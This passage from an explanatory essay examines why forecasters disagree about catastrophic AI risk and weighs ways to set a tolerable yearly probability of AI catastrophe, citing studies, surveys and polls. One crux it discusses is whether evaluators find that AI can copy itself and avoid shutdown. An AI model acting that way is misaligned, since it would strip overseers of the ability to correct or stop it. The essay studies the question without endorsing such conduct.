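| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

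Even the small change in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had increased after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

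The groups differed more in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and its forecasts are older than every model in METR's reviews. Later work only partly makes up for these limits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars about adversarial collaborations in general. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard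 event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. But the result is weak evidence about arguments between opponents, because these people had chosen to attend and their initial median was far above the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Are disputes about AI risk deep?

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of AI optimists and pessimists into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. They observe that the two sides remain divided even though both want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid a catastrophe. Sorting the premises is useful because only some kinds are likely to produce deep disagreement.

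The dispute about the probability of a catastrophe does not fully pass the test, because it is not immune to facts. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their minds, though these may come too late. The dispute about method comes closer to passing, since another long theoretical argument will not persuade someone who distrusts such arguments. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* likewise treats the debate as one about how to reason under radical uncertainty.

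The parties may still disagree about what probability is tolerable after they have agreed on all the relevant facts. For example, two people might agree that a new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and expect the same benefits from it. One thinks that large enough benefits justify the risk. The other thinks that nobody may gamble with the lives of people who have not consented, however large the benefits.

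### Five ways forward

Decision-makers who face a disagreement like this have at least five options.

| Way forward | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A public authority imposes the criterion | The FAA writes the conclusion of an issue paper when the applicant disagrees | The losing side has to comply with a rule it still rejects |
| The parties negotiate it | Lugg saw the two sides of the quota debate moving towards a position both could live with | The result reflects bargaining power as well as reasons |
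| They agree on procedure only | The forecasters shared definitions and questions but kept their own conclusions | There may be no verdict |
| The review reports separate conclusions | Climate planners test each option against many possible futures | Somebody else has to choose between the conclusions |
| The activity waits | magniX waited about two years for the FAA to write conditions for its electric engines | Everyone also waits for the benefits |

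The options look different when one applies them to a single question: what yearly probability that AI causes a catastrophe, if any, is tolerable?

**An authority can impose a numerical limit.** In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that such a rule might prohibit the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage from rising by more than a given number of percentage points. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set such limits, but warn that estimates of the risk are still unreliable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* calls for strict limits like those for other dangerous technologies. It notes that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978 only after several had failed.

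Some people object that AI is too new for a numerical risk limit. OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: insights from the AI Action Summit* describes a discussion in which others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. A better objection is that an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say over the limit, whereas British voters can replace the government that oversees their nuclear regulator.

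**The parties negotiate a number.** If each side rejected everything the other proposed, Krabbe's simple offers and acceptances would not help, and the parties would have to bargain. Suppose one side will accept a risk of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but the midpoint in powers of ten is 1 in 10,000, which is fifty times stricter. The parties would have to agree which midpoint to use before they could meet halfway.

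The best objection is that the people making the agreement may not be the ones who bear the risk. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies the most responsible for dealing with the risks. An agreement between a company and a regulator could leave out users and the public entirely.

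**The parties can agree on procedure only.** Experts seem closer to agreement on procedure. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds averaged 1.56, while the statement that there should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk averaged −0.67. About a third of respondents had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numerical. The parties could therefore agree that each company must publish its risk estimate, explain its method and let outsiders check both.

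However, a procedure can decide the outcome as surely as a number can. CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you know nothing about the other three. What you know supports a probability of only 1/6 for a star, but the probability could be as high as 4/6. If the limit on that probability were one half, the die would pass by the first measure and fail by the second. The procedure determines which measure applies, and a cautious reviewer and an eager developer are unlikely to choose the same one.

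**The review reports separate conclusions.** In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics forecast a 0.12% risk by 2100 and the concerned group forecast 20%. If the risk is the same every year, these are about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 350 a year.

| Yearly limit | On the sceptics' forecast | On the concerned group's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail |
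| 1 in 100,000 | Fail | Fail |

The last limit is the upper boundary that British nuclear inspectors use for accidents that would kill a hundred people or more. Nobody has agreed to apply it to AI, and it covers a single plant, while the forecasts cover all AI systems together. Even so, two groups whose forecasts differ by a factor of more than 150 would agree on whether the risk exceeds this limit. Some of the sceptics had noticed this, and one saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of a vast disaster differently from a 25% chance.

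The middle row shows the weakness of this approach. If the limit falls between the two forecasts, the review gives two opposite verdicts, and a company can quote the one it prefers. Robust decision making, the climate planners' technique, favours options that do acceptably well in many possible futures, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that such techniques are largely untested for frontier AI.

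**The activity can wait until the parties agree.** In an industry that requires permits, this happens by default. Developers of frontier AI generally need no permit, so they can release their models despite a deadlock unless a rule requires them to wait. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* argues for independent oversight because voluntary self-governance alone leaves critical gaps.

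The strongest objection to waiting is that whichever side opposes release could block release by rejecting every proposed number. A time limit would help. For instance, the legislature would choose the number if the parties had not agreed after a year. This would not stop developers in countries without such a rule. An open-ended wait might also lack public support, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

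These options can be combined. A review could follow an agreed procedure and report a verdict under each side's premises. An authority could then decide only when the verdicts differed, though its power would still need a limit.

### Who should choose the limit?

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the least popular of the 98 statements, with an average score of −1.43, was that AI companies alone should set thresholds. Letting companies set them now and governments later was almost as unpopular, at −1.03. Having governments alone set them was less unpopular, at −0.42, but respondents generally wanted several kinds of stakeholder to take part. They disagreed on whether to justify a particular threshold by cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, limits from other industries or people's preferences.

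People in the private sector were close to neutral on whether a capability threshold should follow from an unacceptable level of risk, averaging −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. A panel with many company representatives might therefore never get as far as discussing tolerable risk.

The survey included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and more than half of the 379 experts invited did not take part. A parallel consultation was open to the public but had only 45 participants, eight of whom stressed the need for public consultation. One complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

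Many more people have since encountered the question. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that occurred when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction.

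These results measure worry and support for standards, not the probability people would tolerate. A pollster could ask for that figure directly, but the answer would probably depend on the wording. Among eight billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction equals 800,000 expected deaths, and many people might accept the first description but reject the second.

Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to use panels of different stakeholders for harms such as deception and discrimination, and the same method could work for catastrophes. A panel could include people chosen by lot. It would have time to hear from both sceptics and concerned experts and to compare the limits in aviation and nuclear power, and it could then recommend a range to the legislature.

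The panel would first have to define the harm. The 272 experts defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the 24 risks they considered, they put the probability of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. A yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would be far too strict to meet under that definition, but it might be too lax if the harm were defined as extinction.

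If some members thought that no probability of extinction was tolerable, the panel might have to vote. A vote would settle the question without resolving it in the pragma-dialectical sense, because the members would still disagree. The panel should therefore publish the minority's reasons along with the number, and set a date for reopening the question.
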